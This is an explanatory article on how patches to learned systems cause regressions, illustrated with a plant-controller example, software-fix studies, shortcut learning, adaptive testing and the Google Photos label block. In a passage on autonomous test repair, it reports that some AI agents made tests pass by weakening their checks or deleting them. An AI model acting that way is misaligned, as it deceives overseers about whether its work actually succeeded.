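# Patch-induced regressions: how fixing one failure of a learned system can cause another

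## What a patch is, and how a learned system reacts to one

A patch is a narrow change to a system, meant to correct one observed failure. In systems that learn from data, patches often remove that failure but break something that used to work. For example, an industrial plant's controller might learn from operating records when to shut down the machinery. If it shuts the machinery down unnecessarily when demand is high, engineers might add a rule that blocks shutdowns at those times. The controller then passes the test that showed the problem. But if a real fault later develops during high demand, the rule blocks the shutdown the controller selects, and the damaged machinery keeps running.

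The blocked shutdown is a regression, meaning a case the system handled correctly before a change and handles wrongly after it. Researchers often measure regressions with the negative flip rate, the share of all test cases that are regressions. The harm this rule does depends on how often real faults coincide with high demand.

The controller's policy is its learned mapping from observations to actions. The engineers left the policy unchanged and added an override rule, a hand-written condition that blocks or replaces the policy's output. They could instead have changed the policy itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the needless shutdowns, each paired with the correct action. If the system had been a language model, they could have edited its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user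 input. Each of these changes is a patch if it is meant to fix one observed failure, and each can cause regressions.

### Fixes in ordinary software

Programmers had this problem long before machine learning was common, and their main defence is to divide a program into modules. Each module has a stated job and an interface that specifies its inputs and outputs. If a sorting routine puts two names in the wrong order, a programmer can rewrite it, check it against its stated job and leave the rest of the program alone, because the other parts rely only on receiving a sorted list. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), which grew out of managing the development of a large IBM operating system, recommended careful modules and precise interfaces to prepare a system for change.

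Brooks put the chance that fixing a defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. This is a practitioner's estimate without data, but his explanation for it is good. A defect appears as a local failure but may have effects throughout the system. Someone who makes the smallest possible repair fixes the visible failure and overlooks the distant effects, and that person often didn't write the code. Brooks concluded that programmers should in theory rerun every earlier test after every fix, a practice known as regression testing, but conceded that this is very costly.

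Later measurements are near the bottom of Brooks's range. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, in which simultaneously running parts of a program interfere with each other, the share was 39 percent. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes. These are not pure regression rates, because an incorrect fix may just leave the original bug uncured. The software analyst Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), counted only repairs that contain a new defect and put their share at roughly 7 percent overall, and more than 20 percent in very complex and poorly structured applications.

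Two almost identical patches can differ in whether they break something else. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training AI coding agents, describes a crash in Django, a widely used web framework. A file-processing routine failed when its maximum number of passes was zero, because it first set a flag inside a loop that never ran in that case. Two AI-written patches that looked almost identical both passed the test for the crash, but one caused 30 other tests to fail and the other caused none.

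Current coding agents still often break working code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents runs of 20 consecutive requests on real open-source projects, with each request building on the code left by the last. In 23 to 43 percent of runs, depending on the agent, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request, usually a test from its own earlier work. The agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests they broke. The breakage rate is per run of 20 changes, many of them new features, so it is not directly comparable to the rate per fix that Yin and colleagues measured.

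### What is different in a learned system

Fixes go wrong in ordinary software even though there are ways to contain them, and a learned system mostly lacks those ways. Its behaviour depends on weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many of the same weights help compute the answers to quite different inputs. There is also no written specification to check a repair against. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that engineers turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without outside data. They supply examples instead. Training fits the weights to those examples, and the system's behaviour on every other input is inferred from them. Further training can change that behaviour without anyone intending it.

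A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the effect of shared weights. Suppose the plant controller reads vibration and demand, both measured as the amount above normal, and computes

score = 0.5 × vibration + 1 × demand

The system shuts the plant down when the score is above zero. The weight on demand is far too large, so the system shuts down a healthy plant when it is busy. The engineers retrain on that one failing case, which has vibration 0 and demand 2. Its score is 2 but should be negative.

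Suppose the penalty for a needless shutdown equals the score. A gradient step lowers each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the penalty, which in a linear classifier is the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.7, the vibration weight stays at 0.5 because its input is 0, and the demand weight falls by 0.7 × 2, from 1 to −0.4.

| Situation | Vibration | Demand | Correct action | Score before | Score after |
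|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy plant, high demand | 0 | 2 | Keep running | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Real fault, high demand | 1 | 2 | Shut down | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Real fault, normal demand | 1 | 0 | Shut down | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The step corrects the reported failure, but the system now gets the real fault at high demand wrong, which it got right before. Retraining has caused much the same regression as the rule against shutdowns at high demand did, even though no one wrote such a rule this time.

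After a step on one input, the score of any other input falls by the step size times the dot product of the two inputs (the sum of the products of their matching entries). For the healthy plant and the real fault at high demand, the dot product is 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4, so the fault's score falls by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. For the healthy plant and the real fault at normal demand, the dot product is zero, so that fault's score does not change.

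The classifier could have handled all three cases, because any step size between 0.5 and 0.625 corrects the needless shutdown and still leaves the real fault at high demand with a positive score. Steps of 0.55 and 0.7 both correct the failing case, so engineers who test only that case will judge them equally successful. They will find the difference only if their tests include a real fault at high demand.

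Deep networks follow a similar formula, at least for small steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, considers a network that trains for one step on one example, and asks how its log-probabilities change on another:

change on the other example ≈ −(step size) × A × K × G

G is the prediction gap, or how far the network's output on the training example is from the target. K is the similarity of the two examples, which Ren computes by comparing how the network's outputs on them respond to small changes in the weights. In the two-input classifier, K is the dot product. A is a normalisation term that arises because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Ren derives the formula by treating the network as linear near its current weights, so the error grows with the square of the step size.

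*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same equation to language models that refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training on one prompt shifts the answers to other prompts, and K governs how strongly. K depends on the network's weights as well as on the two prompts, so prompts that look unrelated to a person may be close by this measure. An engineer making a patch can compute K for a given pair of prompts, but only after thinking to check that pair.

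### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues, engineers at Google, gave the problem its usual name in machine learning, the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"). In their basic case, a model has many input features, and a shift in the distribution of one may lead training to change the weights of all the others. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. They extend the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, the choice of data and "essentially every other possible tweak". Taken literally, this is too strong, since the fault at normal demand in the example above kept exactly the same score. The principle is better read as a warning against assuming, without a test, that a given behaviour is unchanged.

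The same paper describes a kind of patch that makes later repairs harder. When a team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, the quick way is to train a small second model that corrects the first model's output. Someone else then trains a third model on top of the second for yet another variation, creating what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade. Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, so when a team improves the bottom model, the layers above go on correcting errors that are no longer there. The cascade can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. They advise building the correction into the original model, by adding features that let it tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

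Sculley and colleagues argued from engineering experience and reported no experiments. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) built and tested a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distance from a pair of camera images, and other models use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. Changing the distance model's training objective cut its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on the improved estimates, but one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75 in average precision, a standard accuracy score for detection, and a pedestrian detector of the same design fell from 34.42 to 27.64.

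The causes differed for cars and pedestrians. The new distance model was better at close range and worse far away, and most cars in the data were far away. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on nearby pedestrians alone, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. The loss in pedestrian detection was therefore avoidable, but only by knowing which part of the training data had become noisier.

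Patches that are safe individually can also cause a regression when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself while in use. In one run, the detector adopted seven changes at once, each of which was safe when tried alone. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed. It recognised 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance.

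### Three outcomes to keep apart

A patch may fail to generalise, change behaviour it was not meant to change, or expose a second fault that was already there. The differences matter for what to do next, but people tend to say in all these cases that the fix "didn't work".

A patch fails to generalise when it fixes the reported case but not other cases with the same cause. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, give an example from automated driving. In 2023 a vehicle was in a fatal crash with a parked firetruck whose lights were on. In 2025 a vehicle with the same driving system crashed in a similar situation involving a parked school bus. Chang and colleagues think both crashes had the same cause, a failure to stop for public service vehicles standing in traffic with pedestrians nearby. They suppose that the developer had patched only the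 firetruck case, but they infer this only from the absence of further reported firetruck crashes.

The same thing happens in conventional code, where the record is clearer. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In one, the developers repaired a flaw in several file systems but missed the same flaw in another, tmpfs.

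Chang and colleagues also calculate how long case-by-case repair takes. Suppose a system fails in M distinct situations, one situation turns up at random in each round, and an attempted fix succeeds with probability p. The expected number of rounds until every situation is fixed is (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). For 1,000 situations and fixes that always succeed, that is about 7,500 rounds, most of them spent waiting for the last unfixed situations to appear. If the situations fall into 50 equal groups with a shared cause, and a fix for a whole group succeeds half the time, the formula gives about 450 rounds. The comparison favours broad fixes, but it assumes that no fix causes a regression, and a broader change has more ways to cause one.

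A patch is too broad when it also changes cases that were already right. The rule against shutdowns at high demand and the gradient step of 0.7 are both examples. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a software fix that removed invisible characters from text. Some of those characters join simple emoji into compound ones, so the fix also altered emoji, and nobody reported the problem for several years. The eventual repair removed only the characters that needed removing.

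One of the kernel cases resembles the plant even more closely. A background program was accepting messages from senders it should have ignored. The developers added a check on the sender, but handled a wrong sender in the same branch as a failed read, and that branch closed the connection and ended the program. A single message from the wrong sender could now stop the program. With the later fix, the program logs the message and continues.

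A patch exposes a second fault when the original failure had been hiding it or cancelling it out. The standard glossary for software testers, as reproduced in imbus' *regression testing* entry, includes such faults by referring to defects "introduced or uncovered" in parts of the software that no one changed. Wu and colleagues construct a small example in which two models make errors that offset each other, and a third combines their outputs into perfect answers. Replacing one of the two with a model that makes no errors leaves the other's errors with nothing to offset them, and the combined answers get worse even after retraining. In the plant, a flawed cooling routine might never have mattered because the needless shutdowns kept the machinery from running hot for long. Even a patch that stopped only the needless shutdowns would expose the flaw.

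If the engineers withdraw the patch, the new failure disappears whether the patch overreached or exposed an existing fault. To tell which happened, they have to find out whether the part that now fails was sound before the change. If it was, they should narrow the patch. Otherwise, narrowing the patch only hides the fault again, and the cooling routine needs its own repair.

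## Finding out what failed and where a fix could go

Many different changes would usually correct a single failing case, and they can have different effects on other cases. An engineer who stops at the first change that works hasn't compared it with the others.

Suppose the plant has two vibration sensors, A and B, and the controller shuts the machinery down whenever A reads above 5, the level that marks a real fault. The mounting of sensor A is loose, which adds 4 to its reading. On a busy day the true vibration is a harmless 2 and sensor B reads 2, but sensor A reads 6, so the controller shuts down a healthy plant. The engineers could respond in at least four ways:

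- Demand ban: block shutdowns when demand is high.
- Reading ban: block shutdowns when sensor A reads 7 or less.
- Two sensors: shut down only when both sensors read above 5.
- Repair: tighten the mounting of sensor A.

All four correct the reported shutdown, but each gets at least one of these new cases wrong:

| New case | Correct action | Demand ban | Reading ban | Two sensors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
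| Real fault (vibration 8), high demand | Shut down | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Healthy plant (vibration 2), normal demand | Keep running | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Healthy plant (vibration 4), high demand | Keep running | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Real fault (vibration 8), normal demand, sensor B dead | Shut down | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Healthy plant (vibration 2), high demand, mounting loose again | Keep running | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

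The repair works because the loose mounting was the cause. If the controller had overweighted demand, as the two-input classifier did, tightening the mounting would have changed nothing. The fixes can also interfere with each other. If the engineers adopt the reading ban and a technician tightens the mounting a year later, a real fault with vibration 6 will read as 6, and the ban will block the shutdown.

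### The steps of a diagnosis

To choose among the four, the engineers need information that the failing case doesn't contain. They start by reproducing the failure, which can be the hardest part with agents, language models that act through software tools, for instance by issuing refunds. An agent's failure is usually a chain of model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, and running the agent again rarely produces the same chain. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a tool that replays a recorded run and executes new code only at chosen points, so a developer can change one component without changing anything else. On six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run identically across 20 repetitions. The developer can keep the replay as a regression test.

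A replay covers only one run, and the engineers also need to know how often the failure occurs. If a system fails in 5 percent of runs, it has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten clean runs after a patch are weak evidence that the patch did anything. It takes 59 runs for the chance of an unbroken string of successes to fall below 5 percent.

Next, they change one feature of the failing case at a time to find the boundary of the failure. In the plant, lowering demand to normal without changing the sensor readings doesn't stop the shutdown, so high demand is not the trigger. Lowering sensor A's reading from 6 to 5 does stop it. In a learned system, the boundary can fall between inputs that a person would treat as the same. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, report that a commercial sentiment classifier labelled "I really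 liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. Changing one feature at a time will miss a failure that needs two conditions at once, so engineers sometimes have to change features in pairs.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real diagnosis that followed much the same steps. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The researchers also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that personality's system prompt, which asks for playful language and had looked like the cause, so rewriting the prompt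 would have left the habit in place elsewhere.

The engineers then look for the same error elsewhere to decide how broad the fix should be. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for "goblin" alone would therefore have been too narrow, while a filter for all animals would have been an over-inclusive rule, one that also applies to cases outside its purpose. If Chang and colleagues are right about the firetruck and school bus crashes, the developer of that driving system skipped this step.

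Developers should also check whether the test is wrong, because a patch that satisfies a wrong test makes a correct system worse. One test in Ribeiro and Lundberg's study required a classifier not to label "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative, though the sentence is plainly negative. A language model had proposed that test, but people also write bad ones. In the same study, 24 progressives and conservatives looked for acceptable political statements that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged. Reviewers confirmed their examples twice as often when the writers expressed their own side's views as when they imitated the other side. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a follow-up tool that lets people answer "Not sure" when they judge a test.

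The last step is to trace the cause, which may lie in the training data, the objective, the specification, the input or the surrounding code. The loose mounting is an input fault, since the controller responds as designed to a wrong number. The goblins came from the objective. OpenAI compared outputs for the same training task with and without the creature words, and the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of datasets. *SelfHeal* (2026) deals with agents that fail because of ordinary bugs in their code, so the fix is to change the code. If nobody has decided what the system should do, such as whether a slight fault should stop the plant at peak demand, the specification is at fault and retraining cannot settle the question.

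### Shortcuts

When a failure comes from the training data, the cause is often a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in that data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

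At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. As with the four fixes for the plant, the choice is open, but here training determines which rule the system learns, and the developers don't see which.

Developers usually test a model on cases held out at random from the data they trained it on. Such a test cannot reveal a shortcut, because the cue the shortcut relies on works equally well in both parts. If the shortcut and the intended rule disagree on a share d of the cases the data source produces, the probability that n random test cases all miss the difference is (1 − d)ⁿ. When the cue never fails in that source, d is zero, and adding test cases doesn't help. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about detectors of fake news and sarcasm, and recommends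 testing on at least one dataset from another source.

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.9935 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But a classifier given only each article's topic label scored 1.000, because real and fake articles never shared a label. The agency's name also appeared in 99.2 percent of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

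Verma tried the obvious patch of removing these cues, but deleting the topic labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered the score only to 0.9814. Also deleting the 1,000 most influential words still left it at 0.926. The classifier was relying on the agency's writing style, which is spread over too many words to delete. On a separate collection of political claims, it ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. A larger neural model scored higher on the original collection but lost more than twice as much average precision on new topics, so the extra capacity only made the shortcut more effective. Anyone who repairs a shortcut has to check which cues the model uses next, because weakening one shortcut can strengthen another.

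Test cases that come from a written rule avoid the problem, but most learned systems have no rule exact enough to run as code. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had one, a clinical protocol for screening radiotherapy requests. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, they planted flaws, including shortcuts, in small networks that screen these requests, then compared each network's decisions with the protocol's on about 400,000 requests. The comparison distinguished every flawed network from the healthy ones and took 0.4 seconds in total.

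### Adaptive testing

Without a written rule, someone has to think of cases the training data left out. Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced adaptive testing, in which a language model proposes the cases and a person judges them, with a tool called AdaTest. The tester starts with a few examples on one topic, such as neutral statements about immigration. The language model writes dozens of similar ones, and the tool runs them through the system under test. The tester reviews only the few that failed or came closest to failing, and keeps the valid ones. The tool adds these to the prompt for the next batch, so later suggestions focus more on the system's weak points. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList, an earlier method in which people write test templates by hand.

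The other half of the method applies the test-fix-retest loop of software engineering to language models. The tester fine-tunes the system on the tests it failed, mixed equally with original training data, and then searches for failures again, because the first repair often adds a shortcut. One sentiment model had labelled neutral statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative. After fine-tuning, it often labelled strongly worded sentences about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round corrected both kinds of error. A company team used the method on a system that detects tasks in emails. Their fix for missed tasks such as "the experiment will be run next week" made the system wrongly flag "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, an error the next round caught.

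Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the side effects of repairs on two models, one that classifies sentiment and one that recognises duplicate questions. They grouped tests into topics and counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20 percent of it wrong. Repairs based on about 50 template examples per topic often broke other topics, while repairs from the full loop, with a similar number of examples, rarely did. Repairs based on data from the first round alone also tended to break topics, so the repeated search accounts for at least part of the benefit.

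Ordinary test data would not have shown which repair was better. On the usual validation set for duplicate questions, accuracy fell from 91.9 percent to 91.0 with the templates and 91.1 with the loop. On a harder set from another source, accuracy was 44.4 percent before either repair, 32.9 with the templates and 53.8 with the loop. The count of broken topics is fairly coarse, because a topic whose error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent still counts as unbroken. Using other thresholds, such as 10 percent, didn't change which method did better.

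Later work extended the search for failures and automated more of the process of finding and fixing them. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) searched for failures on images and again used fine-tuning to patch them. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) studies simulated robots that get stuck in loops or avoid places where something bad once happened. A small rule can break each loop, but a robot may still take a long detour around a spot it has learned to avoid, even when it can see a safe route. Howard proposes automatically evolving test worlds that make such failures worse and so easier to see. Chang and colleagues want developers to map failures onto a "test space" of conditions the task requires, and then to repair the system's behavior across the whole condition.

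AI agents can now both find and repair defects in ordinary software. In a case study in *GBQA* (2026), one agent looked for defects in a computer game while another repaired them, and within three rounds they had found and fixed all three defects. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports less encouraging results from 636 test executions in a large company's interface-testing environment, where agents repaired broken tests with little supervision. Some repair attempts never converged, and some passed only because the agent had weakened a test's checks or deleted the test. A person or agent making a repair should not be free to change the tests used to evaluate it.

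### Google Photos

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label by adding an override rule to the classifier's output, and promised longer-term fixes.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test on 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans still worked. By the time of The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), searches for baboons and orangutans had stopped working too, though lemurs were the exception. A Google spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything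 as a monkey or ape. The block had by then lasted at least eight years and become wider. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated web page, puts its duration at nearly a decade but describes no test.

The block removed the offensive label but caused a regression on every ape photo the app had labelled correctly. It also did not address the cause. Two former employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photos of Black people. Years later, according to another former employee, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cautions that outsiders cannot establish the precise causes of such labels without an independent audit.

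A narrower rule might have blocked the label only in photos that contain a person. But that rule would need a reliable person detector, and one trained on the same data could fail on the same faces. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because few people need to find gorillas and the insult does serious harm. This is a good argument for an emergency measure but a weaker one for a permanent ban, since Google kept improving the technology and, as The New York Times notes, never let users judge the result.

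Blocking by word can be both too broad and too narrow. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays one user's complaint that the app blocks searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" in a private photo library, even where the drug is legal. A search for "hemp" brings up the same pictures.

### Places for a fix

A fix doesn't have to go where the cause is. Google had a problem in its data but put the fix on the output. OpenAI put fixes in several places. It removed the reward that favoured goblins, filtered the training data and retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it also added an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. Users can read and delete that instruction, and OpenAI published a command for deleting it.

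Changes inside the model are harder to inspect, especially when they are large. Nusrat and Nusrat found that direct edits repaired planted flaws by changing a median of 3 of a network's 433 parameters, while fine-tuning changed nearly all of them.

Some fixes change the process around the model without changing the model itself. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite each input with the suspected shortcut changed, then averages the main model's predictions over the versions. This method needs no retraining or access to the weights, and it performs nearly as well as a model fine-tuned on balanced data. However, the best way to weight the average depends on the original training data, and in general it can't be worked out from the trained model and unlabelled test cases alone.

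The table compares the main places for a fix. The speeds are rough, and they leave out the time for diagnosis and testing.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule | Hours to days | Every output that meets the condition, including correct ones | High: delete the rule | High for the rule, lower for the full set of cases it covers |
| Prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | High: restore the old text | High for the text, low for its effect on other requests |
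| Training data | Days to months | Any input whose answer depends on the weights that change | Medium: return to a saved model and lose later improvements | Medium: people can read the examples but not the resulting weights |
| Weights or activations (the model's internal signals) | Minutes to days, once engineers know what to change | One fact or behaviour by design, often more in practice | High if engineers keep the original weights or can switch the change off | Low in large models, better for small edits to small ones |
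| Objective | Weeks to months, because it requires new training | Potentially all behaviour that the training shapes | Low: retrain or return to an older model | Medium: people can read the formula but may not foresee what scores well |
| Surrounding process (sensors, code, human review) | Hours for code, months for equipment | Every case that passes through the changed part | High for code, lower for equipment | High: each part usually has a stated job |

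## How an override rule blocks actions the system needed

An output rule is quick to write and easy to read, but it blocks right outputs as well as wrong ones. Whether it helps depends on how many of the blocked outputs were right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The simplest patch for the plant, the rule against all shutdowns at high demand, can pass its test and still cost the plant a great deal of money.

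### What the ban costs

Suppose the plant runs for 10,000 hours and demand is high in 1,000 of them. In those hours the controller selects 30 shutdowns. Of these, 24 are needless and cost 50,000 each in lost production. The other 6 respond to real faults, and missing one of these faults would wreck machinery and cost 2 million more than the shutdown. These numbers and the table's numbers for normal demand are invented.

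| | Needless shutdowns | Needed shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| High demand (1,000 hours) | 24 | 6 |
| Normal demand (9,000 hours) | 10 | 9 |

The ban stops all 30 shutdowns in the top row. It saves 24 × 50,000 = 1.2 million and loses 6 × 2 million = 12 million, so the plant is 10.8 million worse off. Yet the controller's wrong decisions at high demand fall from 24 to 6, so an engineer who only counts errors will see an improvement, even though their total cost has risen tenfold. If the controller makes one decision an hour, the negative flip rate is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06 percent, which is easy to dismiss.

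The engineers can work out in advance when a ban like this pays. Let n be the number of shutdowns the rule blocks and p the share of them that the plant needed. Let c_false be the cost of a needless shutdown and c_miss the cost of missing a needed one. The ban saves n × (1 − p) × c_false and loses n × p × c_miss, so it pays only if

(1 − p) × c_false > p × c_miss

which rearranges to

p < c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

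Here the ban breaks even if 50,000 / 2,050,000, or about 2.4 percent, of the shutdowns it blocks were responses to real faults. The actual share is 6 out of 30, or 20 percent. One missed fault costs as much as 40 needless shutdowns, so even one real fault among the 30 blocked shutdowns makes the ban lose money. At a share of 20 percent, the ban would save money only if a missed fault cost less than 200,000.

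The formula also shows why the engineers' test didn't reveal the problem. People usually build such a test from complaints, and operators complain about needless shutdowns but not about ones that saved a turbine. The test set therefore holds the 24 needless shutdowns and none of the needed ones, and the ban passes all 24 cases. In that set p is zero, which is below any break-even share, so every ban passes, even one that blocks all shutdowns at all times. The test set also needs real faults at high demand, and the number depends on how often the patch gets them wrong.

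Once the ban is running, the engineers can't estimate p from new data if the system logs only the actions it carries out, because blocked shutdowns aren't recorded. They need to log the actions the controller selected as well as those the rule allowed.

### Rules that cover too much and too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why rules in general have this problem. A rule has a purpose and a condition that determines when it applies. The condition is a generalisation that usually fits the purpose but sometimes doesn't. A restaurant owner who wants diners to eat in peace might ban dogs, because dogs often bark and beg for food. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out even a quiet guide dog. It is also under-inclusive because it allows other disturbances, such as a screaming child.

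The shutdown ban is meant to prevent needless shutdowns. It is over-inclusive because it blocks the 6 needed shutdowns at high demand, and under-inclusive because it allows the 10 needless ones at normal demand. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Extending the ban to all hours would save another 500,000 by blocking the remaining needless shutdowns, but lose another 18 million by blocking more needed ones.

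Schauer argued that a rule makes a difference only if people sometimes follow it even when it defeats its own purpose. If the waiters may admit any dog that seems quiet, they are judging for themselves who will disturb the diners, and the rule has no effect. Any rule that makes a difference will therefore produce some wrong results.

Schauer also thought that officials often treat a rule as a strong presumption and set it aside when following it would be bad enough. A waiter would presumably let in a rescue dog after a gas explosion. Software makes no such exception unless someone programs it to. The ban blocks a shutdown whether a bearing is slightly worn or the turbine is about to break apart.

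### How the damage comes about

Engineers tend to base a rule's condition on where the reported failures cluster, but real dangers may cluster there too. High demand makes the machinery run hot, which causes both the odd readings that mislead the controller and real faults. In the table, real faults occur 6 times per 1,000 hours at high demand and once per 1,000 hours at normal demand. If high demand had no effect on faults, the ban would have blocked one needed shutdown instead of six, and the net loss would have been 0.8 million instead of 10.8 million. Most of the loss therefore comes from the correlation between high demand and real faults, which the engineers could have looked for before they wrote the rule.

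A rule also usually reads fewer variables than the policy it overrides. The controller reads demand, vibration and temperature, but the ban reads only demand. All 30 shutdowns meet the ban's condition, so it must block all of them or none, and with these costs blocking none is better. A narrower rule might block a shutdown only if demand is high and both vibration sensors read below 3. If that rule blocks 18 of the needless shutdowns and none of the needed ones, it saves 900,000.

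Adding conditions to an override rule can also create problems. Each condition relies on a sensor that can fail, and a rule with ten conditions amounts to a second, hand-written policy that someone has to test. Even a rule with few inputs can reflect information that the learned policy lacks. For example, the engineers may know that technicians are working on the machinery this afternoon, while the controller has no input for that.

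A rule that blocks an action doesn't determine which action the system takes instead. Many policies score every available action and take the one with the highest score. Suppose that during a real fault the controller scores shutting down at 9.0, running at full load at 3.1 and running at half load at 3.0. If the rule blocks shutting down, the controller runs the damaged machinery at full load, because that action has the next-highest score. The engineers may have assumed it would reduce the load.

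When the rule blocks the controller's first choice, there is little reason to expect its second choice to be good. A controller that learns from operating records learns which action the operators took, and during a real fault they always shut the plant down. The records therefore contain almost no information about which of the other actions is least bad. The engineers can avoid relying on the second choice by writing a replacement into the rule, such as "run at half load instead", but they then have to check that half load is safe in every case the rule covers.

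The ban can also put the system in situations it never trained on. Operators stopped the machinery within minutes of a serious vibration reading, so the operating records contain almost no examples of a plant that has been running for three hours with a broken bearing, which is what the ban produces. Vibration and temperature may go beyond anything in the training data, and the controller's output is then a guess. When demand falls and the ban lifts, the controller is again able to shut the plant down, but it may not do so.

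Testing the ban against old records doesn't expose this problem. Engineers can replay a recorded fault and see that the ban blocks the shutdown, but they can't see what would have happened next, because the plant did shut down in the recording. To find out, they need a simulator that models the damage as it develops, or a careful trial on equipment they are willing to lose.

Finally, rules can conflict. Suppose an overheating incident a year later leads another team to add a rule that forces a shutdown whenever the coolant is above 90 degrees. On a hot afternoon with high demand, one rule forbids the shutdown and the other requires it. The outcome may depend on which rule the program runs last, and perhaps nobody chose that order. Rules can also combine to leave no permitted action, for instance if one forbids stopping, another forbids reducing the load and a third forbids running hot.

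Each rule can pass its own test, because the problem appears only when several conditions hold at once. Five rules make 10 pairs to check and 20 rules make 190, not counting groups of three or more. One way to address this is a shield, a layer of rules that engineers compute from a model of the environment so that at least one safe action is always allowed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A milder override delays an action instead of forbidding it. In the plant, a rule might hold each shutdown at high demand for ten minutes so that an operator can cancel the needless ones. Suppose the delay adds 100,000 of damage to each real fault. The break-even share of real faults rises to 50,000 / 150,000, or 33 percent. The actual share is 20 percent, so the delay saves more (1.2 million) than it costs (600,000). This assumes the operator is watching and judges every case correctly. If the operator cancels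 nothing, the delay saves nothing and still costs 600,000.

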